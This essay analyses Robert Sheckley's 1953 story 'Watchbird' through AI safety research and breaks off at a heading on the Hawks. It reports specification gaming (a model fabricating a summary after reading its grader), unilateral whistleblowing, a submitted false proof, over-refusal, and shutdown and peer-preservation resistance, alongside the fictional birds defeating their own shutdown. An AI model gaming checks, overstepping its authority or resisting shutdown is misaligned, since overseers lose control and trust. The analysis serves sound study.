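# Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (1953): a story about machines that enforce a badly defined rule

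## The story and how the watchbirds are built

"Watchbird" is a science fiction story by the American writer Robert Sheckley about flying machines that stop murders before they happen. It first appeared in the February 1953 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction*, edited by H. L. Gold, with illustrations by Ed Emshwiller. Emory University's contents list for the issue classes it as a novelette, which is longer than a short story and shorter than a novel. Frederik Pohl reprinted it the same year in the anthology *Shadow of Tomorrow*, and Sheckley included it in his 1960 collection *Notions: Unlimited*, according to Author Wars' *Watchbird*. Tangent Online's *Watchbird* covers a radio version, also from 1953. The story is in the public domain in the United States, and Project Gutenberg has offered it as a free e-book since 2009.

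Sheckley (1928–2005) published his first story in May 1952, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Sheckley, Robert*, so "Watchbird" belongs to the first year of a long career. *Robert Sheckley, 77, Writer of Satirical Science Fiction, Is Dead*, the New York Times obituary (Jonas, 2005), credits him with around 400 short stories and more than 15 novels. It describes him as a satirist interested in scientific apparatus only so far as it served the joke or the point. "Watchbird" fits that description, with just enough engineering to make the plot run.

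The story opens at a meeting where a US government representative tells seven manufacturers that the President has approved watchbirds for every city and town. One of the seven, Gelsen, has doubts about letting the machines learn, but gives way. At first violent crime falls by half, and then further. Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. The machines start protecting animals, plants, cars and themselves, until farmers cannot harvest their crops and parts of the country go hungry. Since the birds now attack anyone who tries to switch them off, the government orders the manufacturers to build Hawks, armored machines that hunt and destroy watchbirds. Gelsen asks what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone, and nobody has an answer. In the last lines, a Hawk closing in on a watchbird discovers that there are other kinds of living organism and that it has to kill those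 too.

### Sensing, striking and sharing

Most of what the reader learns about the detector comes from a police captain trying to remember the Sunday supplements, so the account is imprecise. Criminologists found that people about to kill give off a different sort of brain wave, and that their glands "act funny" as well. Scientists built a device that flashed when it picked up these signs. It was too big to move around, so they made a smaller unit and tried it in a few police stations, but officers could not get to the crime in time. A watchbird solves that problem because it flies and carries its own weapon, but it also acts without a police officer to decide how to respond to the signal.

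Sheckley follows one bird through a complete patrol. It flies a long search curve while built-in senses track its position and its eyes and ears work as a single unit. When it catches the edge of a sensation, a "correlation center" compares the sensation with electrical and chemical data in the bird's memory files, finds a match and trips a relay. The bird spirals down toward the strengthening signal. On the ground, a frightened thief named Dinelli is pointing a gun at a grocer who keeps walking toward him. Just as Dinelli is about to fire, a bolt of electricity throws him on his back, and the shot wrecks a display of breakfast food. The grocer is unhurt, and by the time he telephones the police, the bird has gone.

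Back on its curve, the watchbird works through the facts about murder it has just picked up, several of them new to it. It sends them to all the other watchbirds at once and receives their findings the same way. Sheckley says that information, methods and definitions all pass over this network. The characters pay too little attention to the definitions. Bad information, such as a false sign of an approaching attack, may make the other birds dive at the wrong person, but a bad definition changes what every watchbird in the country tries to prevent. No person approves either kind of update before the birds act on it.

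The government divides the country into seven areas and gives one manufacturer a monopoly in each, as with the telephone service, but all seven companies build the same standardized machine. No one monitors the birds once they are in the air, and there is no central control from which an operator could recall them. Their only regular contact with their makers is a weekly repair check, for which a built-in order brings each bird home. When Washington eventually asks for a shutdown, Macintyre, Gelsen's chief engineer, explains that the staff will have to turn the birds off one by one as they come in. The birds pass mistakes to one another immediately, but a correction takes up to a week to reach the whole fleet even when everything works.

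### The five conditions

Macintyre was a consulting engineer on the original watchbird six years earlier, and it is Macintyre who recites what the designers put into the circuits. Gelsen, who runs a factory that makes the things, has known this "only generally" and hears it in full after the first week's reports have already arrived. There are five conditions:

1. The watchbird has a purpose, which is to stop living organisms from committing murder. Everything else in the design serves this.
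2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism ends up "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions" of another. This gives the word "murder" in condition one its content.
3. Certain chemical and electrical changes reveal most murderers. This connects the purpose to the sensors, and tells the bird what to look for on an ordinary patrol.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without those changes. For the bird, then, the absence of the usual signs no longer clears anybody.
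5. Data that bear on condition two can reveal these other killers. This tells the bird where to look when its sensors pick up nothing: at the definition, and at any facts that match it.

Macintyre says that conditions one to three cover routine work, and that conditions four and five are for the learning circuits, which find new signs and new definitions of murder.

The division matters more than Macintyre seems to notice. A bird with only conditions one to three dives when it detects the gland smell and brain wave identified by research on human murderers. The definition in condition two could be worded almost any way without changing the bird's behavior much, because the sensors in effect determine whom it strikes. Once conditions four and five are added, the bird must also find killers who give off no such signs, and it has only the definition to decide whom to strike.

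This test is very broad. Condition two isn't limited to human victims, although everyone at the meeting has them in mind. It also leaves out intention, the law, and whether the organism might benefit, as a patient does from surgery. "Maltreating" includes harm well short of death. The phrase "living organism" causes most of the trouble later, because no one has told the birds what counts as one.

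None of this shows at first, because the learning circuits work as their designers wanted. In the story's example, a hired killer named Roger Greco leans against a wall, waiting for a stranger to come out of a building. He feels no anger or excitement and is not thinking of anything in particular, so he gives off none of the chemical and electrical signs, and a watchbird that relied on condition three would fly past him. A watchbird finds him anyway by extrapolating from what other birds have sent it, and knocks him down before he can shoot. The intended victim walks to a car without noticing.

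### The 70 percent, and Gelsen's objection

The manufacturers wanted machines that learn because of killers like Greco. The government representative reminds the meeting that without learning circuits, watchbirds would stop an estimated 70 percent of murders. The other 30 percent come from people who, as the captain puts it, don't have the brain waves, "or their glands don't work or something." The source of the estimate is awkward for Gelsen, who had himself testified that the birds would not be completely efficient without learning.

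The figure of 30 more lives saved in every hundred accounts for only one kind of error, the murder that a bird misses. Nobody at the meeting asks about or estimates how often a bird with learning circuits would strike someone who was not committing murder. The manufacturers are therefore comparing a known benefit with a harm that they have not tried to measure.

Gelsen says he is "one hundred per cent in favor" of a machine to stop murder and objects only to the learning circuits, which seem to animate the machine and give it "a pseudo-consciousness." When pressed, he objects on moral grounds that decisions which rightfully belong to people should not pass to a machine. One of the other company presidents replies that the watchbird will merely reinforce the decisions honest men have always made. The government representative agrees and adds a more serious argument. Handing a human problem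 to a machine is sad, the representative says, but there is no other way to stop a murderer before the blow, and it would be unfair to the innocent people killed every year to hold the watchbird back "on philosophical grounds." Gelsen unhappily concedes.

The representative's argument is a good one, since a vague unease is a weak reason to accept a known number of deaths. But he overlooks the middle option that Gelsen's objection leaves open, which is to deploy the 70 percent machine and keep working on the rest. His argument also depends on the company president's assumption that the birds will apply the same idea of murder that honest men do, and nobody checks that assumption against condition two.

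Gelsen tries again with Macintyre, in private. The engineer assumes he has the familiar worry that machines will become conscious and decide to rule the world. He replies that an M.I.T. calculator is far more complex than a watchbird and isn't conscious, and that a watchbird is no more dangerous than a car or a thermometer and does what its stimuli make it do. Gelsen then makes the stronger objection that the birds can act on what they learn and no one is monitoring them. Macintyre answers that the birds must learn if they are to stop all murders, which is true but doesn't address the objection. When Gelsen calls the machines inhuman, Macintyre says that this is the best thing about them, since nobody can bribe or drug a watchbird. He then turns to the five conditions, which he calls "foolproof."

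Macintyre turns out to be right that the birds will not become conscious. The narrator says explicitly that they feel neither accomplishment nor fear of failure. Gelsen is right that something is wrong, but he looks for the problem in the machine's inner life, when the problem is in the rule that people wrote. A review on the site SFF Remembrance makes a similar point, that Gelsen has a bad feeling about the birds but cannot explain how they would cause trouble.

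### Three terms from AI research

Macintyre, the engineer, eventually finds the fault. When complaints are pouring in, he tells Gelsen that everyone assumed the watchbirds would think as people do, and that the conditions needed qualifying. AI researchers now have terms for this kind of problem, and three of them are easy to confuse.

Misspecification means that a stated goal or rule differs from what the people who set it meant. Suppose a parent tells a babysitter not to open the door to anyone, and the babysitter leaves the child's grandmother standing in the rain. The babysitter followed the instruction in good faith, but it excluded more people than the parent intended. Misspecification is a fault in the rule, so it exists whether or not anyone has acted on the rule.

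*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." Its everyday example is a student who gets marks for correct homework by copying a classmate's answers. It also describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The robot's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over, which raised that face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behavior to a misspecified task rather than a defect in the learning method, which had found an effective way to earn the reward the designers had set.

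The term "specification gaming" is still used for much newer systems. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on whatever evaluates the work. Every leading model tested did this at least some of the time in most of the eight test settings. In one run, a language model had to summarize a set of articles and found that one of the files was empty. It read the grading program, saw that the program checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary for the missing article.

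Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the stated goal is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues use the term for a system that keeps its capabilities in situations unlike its training but pursues the wrong goal there. They trained a program to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the program still dodged the obstacles skillfully and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same results in every training level, and the program had learned to go right even though the reward was for reaching the coin.

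In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an everyday example. They imagine an AI assistant that learns to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice likes to meet friends in restaurants, so the assistant books restaurants. When the pandemic comes, Alice wants video calls, but the assistant keeps booking tables as competently as before. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from specification gaming, in which the feedback is wrong because it rewards something the designers do not want. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is right but fits more than one goal, and the system learns one that its designers did not have in mind.

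The remedies therefore differ. A teacher who wants to stop the copying has to change what earns marks. In the coin game, the reward needed no change, so Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels instead. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the levels made the program far more likely to go after it.

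## How a rule against murder comes to protect every living thing

The learning circuits prove effective when the watchbirds catch Greco, a hired killer. The next person they catch is a slaughterhouse worker, whom a watchbird knocks out. Greco kills for a living and gives off none of the usual signs of a murderer, and presumably the same is true of the slaughterhouse worker. Greco's victim is human and his trade is illegal, but condition two, the watchbirds' definition of murder, doesn't mention humans or the law. A watchbird that can apply the definition to Greco can therefore apply it to the slaughterhouse worker too.

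Gelsen guesses that the learning circuits are responsible, but he is not very troubled. He sends word that the packers should mechanize their slaughtering, and thinks the birds only need to be "a little more discriminating." His advice fits the wording of the rule, because condition two covers only violence by a living organism, and a slaughtering machine is not one. The advice stops working once the birds start to count machines as alive.

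### From the slaughterhouse to the radio

The next watchbird gets into a prison and stops an execution, knocking down the warden and two guards. Another knocks a farmer named Ollister off his wagon as he raises a whip to his horse. A hunter aims at a deer, and a watchbird stops him before he can fire. Hundreds of fishermen telephone Gelsen, and one says that his family is starving. When an old man tries to swat a fly with a rolled newspaper, a watchbird gives him a mild shock, which stops his weak heart.

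When one manufacturer, Monroe, turns off some of his birds, the rest apparently conclude that watchbirds are living organisms too. A watchbird then drives a surgeon away from the operating table and stands guard while the patient dies. When a driver named Jackson pulls over for a nap, a bird stops him from switching off his engine. Farmers can't harvest because grain is alive, and can't plow because the birds have decided that the Earth is alive. The birds treat turning off a radio as killing it, because its voice stops, the glow of its tubes fades and it grows cold. They also police other species, and one executes a butterfly for "outraging a rose."

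Most of these cases need no new idea about life. They follow from condition two as the designers wrote it.

| Whom the watchbirds stop | What in condition two leads to it | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughterhouse worker, hunter, fishermen, man with the newspaper, farmers at harvest | "Living organism" takes in animals and plants | Limiting the victims to human beings |
| Farmer with the whip | "Maltreating" takes in harm short of death | Limiting the victims to human beings, or the act to killing |
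| Warden and guards | No mention of the law | An exception for lawful executions |
| Surgeon | No mention of the purpose of the act | An exception for medical treatment |
| Control engineer, driver, radio listener | No definition of "living organism," so the birds add machines | A definition that leaves out machines |
| Farmers at the plow | No definition of "living organism," so the birds add the Earth | A definition that leaves out the planet |

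The cases of animals, plants, surgery and execution are simple misspecification, because the rule forbids things its designers never meant to forbid. Machines and the Earth become protected for a different reason. The designers left "living organism" undefined, and the learning circuits fill the gap by comparison. The watchbird over Jackson's car concludes that the car is alive because it is made of metal, as watchbirds are, and because it runs. This reasoning relies on the watchbirds' earlier mistaken conclusion that they are alive themselves.

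A short review on a University of Sydney site, *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, attributes the catastrophe to learning combined with "absolute literal-mindedness." This explains the surgery well but the car less well, since a literal reading of "living organism" would not include a parked car.

### Does "specification gaming" fit?

A watchbird that stops a surgeon from operating on a dying patient fits the broad definition of specification gaming given by Krakovna and colleagues, which is behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, gives a similar definition that also covers this case: the agent optimizes an explicit metric "while violating the spirit of the task."

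Many people use the term more narrowly, for a system that finds a loophole and gets credit without doing the work. The robot that flipped its block and the language model that read its grading program and made up a summary both did this. The watchbirds don't fit this narrower meaning, because they are really trying to follow their rule and would continue even if nobody were scoring them.

Langosco and colleagues write that a system with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly on that reward, whereas in goal misgeneralization it scores poorly on the reward that trained it. The bird in the operating room scores perfectly against condition two. The bird over the car has no clear score, because condition two leaves unclear whether a car is an organism.

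### Macintyre's exceptions and Gelsen's reply

As complaints pile up, Macintyre decides that the designers "ought to have qualified the conditions." Gelsen answers that they would first have to know "just why and what murder is," and that if they knew that, they wouldn't need the watchbirds. Macintyre disagrees. He thinks somebody only has to tell the birds that some things that look like murder are not. When Gelsen asks why the birds should stop fishermen, Macintyre asks why they shouldn't. Fish are living organisms, he says, and people just don't think that killing them is murder.

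Gelsen is wrong that a perfect definition of murder would make the birds unnecessary. The police already knew that shooting a grocer was murder, but they couldn't get there in time to stop it.

Pullman (2020) is more convincing about the definition itself. *The Three Lessons of the Watchbirds and the Hawks* compares condition two with a more traditional definition, "the unlawful premeditated killing of one human being by another," and finds the watchbirds' version too broad. The traditional wording would have spared almost everyone in the table. But it might also have let the grocer die in the story's first rescue, because the thief Dinelli, whom a watchbird stops, is about to shoot in a panic and had planned only a robbery. Exceptions are hard to word too. An exception for surgery has to exclude the surgeon who means to kill, and Gelsen's own idea of sparing people in "a legitimate profession"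 requires the bird to know which professions are legitimate.

Macintyre's exceptions would also come too late for some cases. An engineer listing acts that resemble murder might include slaughtering animals and executing prisoners, but probably not switching off a car.

### Deaths that the rule leaves out

Condition two defines murder as an act, so the birds don't intervene when people or animals die because nobody acted. Sheckley says explicitly that they ignore starvation because it is "an act of omission." Cattle starve in their pens in Chicago because farmers in the Midwest can't cut hay. The surgeon's patient dies in front of a watchbird that has followed its rule correctly.

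The manufacturers had defended the watchbirds by counting lives saved, but the machines they built count attacks. At first, preventing attacks also saves lives, as when a bird stops a thief from shooting a grocer. But once the birds treat harvests and operations as attacks, stopping them can cause deaths. The birds' rule doesn't treat those deaths as failures, however many there are.

### Programs that learn the wrong goal

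In the video game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues' program ran to the right instead of going for the coin, and this remains the standard example of goal misgeneralization. To test whether the program was heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made the wall permeable. The program reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how little the coin mattered to a program that had trained with it always at the right-hand end. When the coin could be elsewhere, the program picked it up in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline that ignored the coin ran into it by chance in 55.50 percent. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment and found that scattering the coin over just the last fifth of each training level was enough for the program to learn to go after it anywhere.

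Like the watchbirds, the CoinRun program keeps its skill while doing the wrong thing. But the reward for reaching the coin was right, whereas condition two of the watchbirds' rule is wrong, so CoinRun does not help explain the slaughterhouse or the surgery. It is closer to the parked car, where a learning system applies an idea to situations its designers did not consider.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how that happens. They trained 108 programs to find an object of a particular color and shape in a small maze, such as a red cross. Some learned one goal and others learned two in sequence. The researchers then put each program in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The programs' choices were orderly, even though nothing in their training had prepared them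 to choose between two objects. Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each program, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the pairs they had held back for checking.

The programs favored objects that shared features with the goal they had trained on, and shape generally affected their choices more than color. The watchbird generalizes similarly when it moves from "metal and running" to "alive." Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. The experiments used toy mazes, but they suggest that adding to what a machine has already learned, as Macintyre hopes to do, may not correct it.

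### Killing a process

Language models can misapply a rule in a similar way. In 2024 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which measures over-refusal with 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 that are dangerous. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on safety filters, gives the example of a request about how to "kill a process." This means stopping a running program, so a model that refuses to help is making nearly the same mistake as a watchbird guarding a radio.

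XSTest therefore catches both kinds of error, refusing too much and refusing too little. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tested a model just after safety training that had taught it a fixed refusal. The model refused 76.0 percent of the dangerous requests and 9.2 percent of the harmless ones.

Most models interpret the harmless requests correctly. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), previous-generation commercial models, including Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, fully answered 88 to 94 percent of them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be getting too easy for the best models, so researchers have built harder tests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced one with 580 prompts, each marked with the words likely to trigger a refusal, and another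 that uses multi-turn conversations to check whether a model takes context into account.

The newest models do better still. In the system card released with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal by the model itself. The remaining problem comes partly from classifiers, separate filters that block requests in risky areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic said that the classifiers for the later Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution," though with fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch. The government representative made the same trade when he chose the learning circuits. However, Anthropic is tracking the false alarms, and they do less harm because the user loses an answer rather than receiving an electric shock.

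### A model that reports wrongdoing on its own

AI models have also taken action against people who appeared to be doing wrong. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a test at a simulated pharmaceutical company. The model had access to files and email, and was told to "act boldly in service of your values." While answering a simple question from a simulated user, it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. Before the user could step in, it emailed the Food and Drug Administration and a federal inspector general, and copied the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organization ProPublica.

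Anthropic called this kind of intervention "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that it could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. A search of 414 test conversations found 58 cases in which Opus 4 took surprising, high-impact action without a direct prompt, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. Anthropic said the whistleblowing had appeared only in tests that gave the model both broad access to tools and special instructions to take initiative.

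A few months later, in October 2025, Anthropic published Petri, a tool for testing models automatically, and used it to place models from several developers inside fictional organizations. The models had routine jobs, such as summarizing documents, and evidence of wrongdoing was buried in the files. Some tried to report the organization even when the supposed offense was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water at sea or adding sugar to candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may be following familiar story patterns more than a consistent aim of reducing harm. Secret dumping looks like a crime, much as a scalpel going into a patient looks like an attack. The models reported far less when researchers removed the instructions that gave them freedom to act.

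Developers can limit this behavior by not giving a model a grand purpose to enforce. OpenAI's explanation of the rules it writes for its models says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." The models are supposed to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in an order of priority. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting machines report wrongdoing by the companies that make them, but only through authorized channels. A report would normally go to the company's compliance office first, and straight to an outside auditor or regulator only if the matter was urgent. Before treating the report as protected whistleblowing, the institution would check that the claim was coherent and that reliable evidence did not contradict it. In Sheckley's story, nobody checks a watchbird's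 conclusion before it delivers an electric shock.

### Would anyone write such a rule?

A skeptic may object, with some justification, that no competent engineer would write condition two. Replacing "living organism" with "human being" would have taken a minute and prevented the famine. Sheckley needed the bad wording because he was writing satire.

Even with the correction, the watchbirds would still have attacked the surgeon and the executioner. There was also a reason to choose broad words, since the learning circuits were meant to catch murders that the birds would otherwise miss, and any narrower word might miss some. Professionals have made mistakes on much easier tasks, such as describing to a robot what it means to put one block on top of another.

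Some of the difficulty is mathematical. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues about goals expressed as numerical rewards. Suppose that designers have a true goal and a different stand-in that a machine can measure. They want the stand-in to be "unhackable," meaning that no change in behavior can raise its score while lowering the true one. If the machine may behave in any way, including at random, this is possible only when one of the two rewards is constant and therefore useless as a goal. Once the designers restrict the range of behavior, there are unhackable pairs in which neither reward is constant. The watchbirds follow a written rule, not a reward, so the proof does not strictly apply to them, but it gives some support to Macintyre's proposed restricting circuit, which would limit what the birds can act against.

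### Would a clever machine know what people meant?

A machine that can learn what a murderer looks like should also be able to learn that people don't call fishing murder. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore makes a version of this argument about far more powerful machines in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015). He criticizes thought experiments in which an AI meant to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that such a machine would have to know, as any intelligent system would, that its reasoning can go wrong, and yet treat its conclusion about the drip as beyond question while its programmers told it the plan was a mistake. He calls this refusal to question its conclusions the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility." He says a machine with such a basic contradiction would have made similar mistakes all along and would never have become powerful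 enough to be a threat.

One reader asked why a machine would switch goals if its programmers defined benevolence badly and wrote that definition, B001, into the code as its goal. The machine might work out that they really wanted B002, but its goal would still be B001. Another reader accused Loosemore of using "benevolence" for both what people mean by it and how the code defines it. Loosemore answered that the difference between those two meanings was the subject of his essay, and that his critics were repeating the position he had set out to refute.

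The first reader's reply describes the watchbirds well. Even if a bird learned that people don't regard fishing as murder, none of the five conditions would make it act on that knowledge, because they refer to organisms and violence and never to what the makers wanted. Loosemore is right that designers can build in a check with the programmers, and that doing so isn't difficult in principle. That is a reason to add the check, but the watchbirds' designers didn't add one.

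Current language models have changed the part of the dispute about knowledge, because they learn the ordinary use of "murder" from enormous amounts of human writing and don't need a definition. Any leading model can explain why switching off a radio isn't murder. But a model that can describe what people want may still not act on it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that training on feedback can reward "the *appearance of correctness*" instead of finished work. Anthropic found a clear case while reviewing the training of Claude Opus 4, which it had accidentally asked to prove a false theorem. The model found a counterexample, wrote in its reasoning that it should be honest with the user, and then submitted a plausible-looking proof.

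## Lethal force, the failed shutdown and the machines sent to hunt the watchbirds

The designers' original directives allowed a watchbird to kill a murderer "if all other means failed." Sheckley gives the reasoning as a question, "Why spare a murderer?" The hired killer Greco dies this way early in the story. A watchbird knocks him down twice, but each time he tries to aim again, and the third blow kills him.

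Later the birds begin to use lethal shocks routinely. They have worked out that murder and violent crime have "increased geometrically" since they went into service, and they take this as proof that their first methods failed. Sheckley calls it simple logic to try B if A doesn't work.

### A rise in murder that the birds created

Some invented numbers show where the logic goes wrong. Suppose people made 1,000 murderous attacks a week before the watchbirds. The birds stop 750 of them, leaving 250, which matches Sheckley's remark that violent crime halved and then halved again. The learning circuits then extend "living organism" to animals, plants and machines, and the birds count another million killings a week, such as fish caught, flies swatted and engines switched off.

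| Invented weekly figures | Before the watchbirds | After the first weeks | After the definition widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on people that succeed | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
| Other killings that the birds count | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Total murders on the birds' record | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000,250 |

The recorded total is now a thousand times what it was at the start, although people are safer. Fish and flies were dying at the start too, but the birds did not count them then. If the birds had applied the wider definition to the earlier period, they would have put the old total at 1,001,000 and seen a fall of 750. When government statisticians change the definition of unemployment, they recalculate the old figures so that they can be compared with the new ones.

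The birds also seem to change what "failed" refers to. With Greco, other means had failed because he kept getting up. By harvest time, other means have failed because murder is up across the country, so a farmer can be killed without getting a mild shock first. Sheckley doesn't give the exact wording of the provision, but a designer thinking only of Greco could easily have missed the second reading.

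Lethal force can't reduce the total number of murders while the definition of murder keeps growing, so the birds will never see evidence that they have gone too far. Sheckley doesn't address the inconsistency that no watchbird ever dives at another, even though a watchbird that counts itself as a living organism and kills a farmer has committed murder under condition two.

### Why homicide goes up

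The police captain, who had cut his Homicide squad to a skeleton crew, calls everyone back because homicides have risen by 50 percent. Officer Celtrics thinks this is because the watchbirds are "too busy guarding cars and slugging spiders."

The same invented numbers partly support him. At first the birds face only 1,000 attacks a week. Later they face about a million, and they treat the death of a blade of grass as seriously as the assassination of a President. Sheckley describes them as striking a thousand times a day, or 7,000 times a week. If they pick their targets without regard to species, they reach about seven in every thousand. They therefore stop about seven of the 1,000 attacks on people, down from 750, and the number that succeed rises from 250 to 993.

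That is much more than a 50 percent rise from the low point, which would be 375. But the captain also says that there is more murder now than ever before, and a 50 percent rise from the old level would be 1,500. Spreading the birds thin cannot explain that figure, because the number would only return to 1,000 even if they stopped nobody. The story offers two other causes, the shrunken Homicide squad and the famine.

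### The shutdown that taught the birds to resist

Washington orders a temporary shutdown while the complaints are still mostly about fishermen and hunters. The staff can turn the birds off only one by one, at the weekly repair check. Monroe, the West Coast manufacturer, has already shut down about a quarter of his birds. If the seven companies have equal fleets, that is less than 4 percent of the country's watchbirds, but it is enough to alert the rest.

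Condition two covers "otherwise stopping the functions" of a living organism, which fairly describes switching off a machine. The birds only had to add themselves to the list of organisms. Gelsen guesses that they did so by correlating the data from Monroe's plant. He is in his own repair room, where the senior control engineer is lying in a corner, regaining consciousness after trying to turn off a bird. Gelsen protests that the machines have no sense of self-preservation. The assistant engineer invites him to try turning one off himself and says he doesn't expect any more birds to come in.

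The watchbirds still have a built-in order to return, but the order to preserve life is stronger, and it now covers their own lives. The manufacturers' shutdown plan relied on the birds to return on their own, and it ran slowly enough for the fleet to learn from the first few cases.

### Two reasons to resist

Gelsen's protest is partly right. A watchbird gives no special priority to its own survival and defends itself for the same reason that it defends a radio. Defending itself even shortens its life, because it avoids the factory and so goes without repairs. Macintyre expects the whole fleet to wear out within a year.

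AI researchers usually worry about a different reason for a machine to resist being turned off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that the robot should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it more briefly in slides that appear as Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017): "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Researchers call this an instrumental reason, because staying on is only a means to another goal. A robot can have this reason without having a survival instinct or believing that it is alive.

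The watchbirds don't seem to reason this way, because they come in to the repair room as ordered until they class themselves as living. A bird that is switched off can't prevent murders, so this reasoning would have given them grounds to avoid the room from the first week.

The watchbirds would have obeyed the order to return if the designers had excluded machines from the definition of "living organism" before anyone turned off a bird, because no stronger order would have conflicted with it. The same definition would not stop the chess robot, or a watchbird that could plan ahead, from resisting shutdown.

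*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) proposed a remedy for the instrumental case. The robot's goal is whatever is good for a particular human, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, giving the human a chance to switch it off.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 points to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth minus 10.

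- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a human who knows which case holds will allow the good plan and stop the bad one.

The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone, but only if it is unsure whether its plan is good. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide, and it loses by waiting if the human sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot sometimes should not defer to a human. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch.

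This remedy could have worked on the watchbirds too. A bird that was unsure whether its makers meant it to protect machines could take an engineer's attempt to switch it off as evidence that they didn't. The five conditions leave no room for such doubt. Even with that doubt, the remedy can fail. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the machine and the human each see only part of the situation, the machine can still have a reason to disable its switch, even if the human is perfectly rational. A watchbird over a city and an engineer in a factory would each have only a partial view most of the time.

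Another approach is to remove the machine's preference for running longer. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried this by training programs in small grid worlds to collect coins without favoring long games over short ones. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that such a program will pass up a longer game about half the time, however many more coins it could collect there. The method would not have helped in Gelsen's repair room, because a watchbird with no preference about its own lifespan would still defend itself as one of the organisms it had to protect.

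Thorstad also thinks the instrumental argument proves less than people assume. It shows that staying switched on helps a machine achieve a given goal, but the machine may have other goals, including respecting what people ask of it. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather keep what it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to. This is a fair criticism of the general argument, but it doesn't apply to the watchbirds, whose designers gave them no such second goal.

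Recent tests of language models have produced behavior that resembles both routes. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that some models resisted shutdown to finish a task. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues found that others protected another model without being instructed to. Thorstad points out that clearer instructions completely eliminated the first behavior in three leading models.

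### Would an off switch have ended the story?

A reader may feel that the plot depends on an absurd omission, the lack of a master switch in Washington that would have let the government end the crisis in a morning.

The designers should have included a shutdown signal that reached all the watchbirds at once. It would have worked on the day Washington telephones Gelsen, because the birds have not yet decided that they are alive, and none would have been left running to learn from the others.

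The watchbirds have off switches, and Monroe's staff used at least hundreds of them, but the engineers can't reach a switch unless the bird cooperates. A watchbird knocked down the warden as he reached for the control of the electric chair, and a master switch would have much the same problem once the birds had changed their definition of what is alive. The birds act on intentions, and by their definition an official about to stop thousands of living organisms with one button would be the worst murderer in the country. The official might succeed, since the birds miss most of what they are looking for, but nobody could count on that.

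Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, considers the same objection as roboticists put it to nervous visitors, "We can always unplug it!" He argues that if the chess robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the owner permanently, because a goal about chess gives it no reason not to murder. The watchbirds also end up fighting their makers, even though their only goal is to prevent murder.

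A switch is also useful only if someone is willing to use it. To use one after the first slaughterhouse worker was knocked unconscious, Gelsen would have had to give up a very popular success because of one man.

### The Hawks

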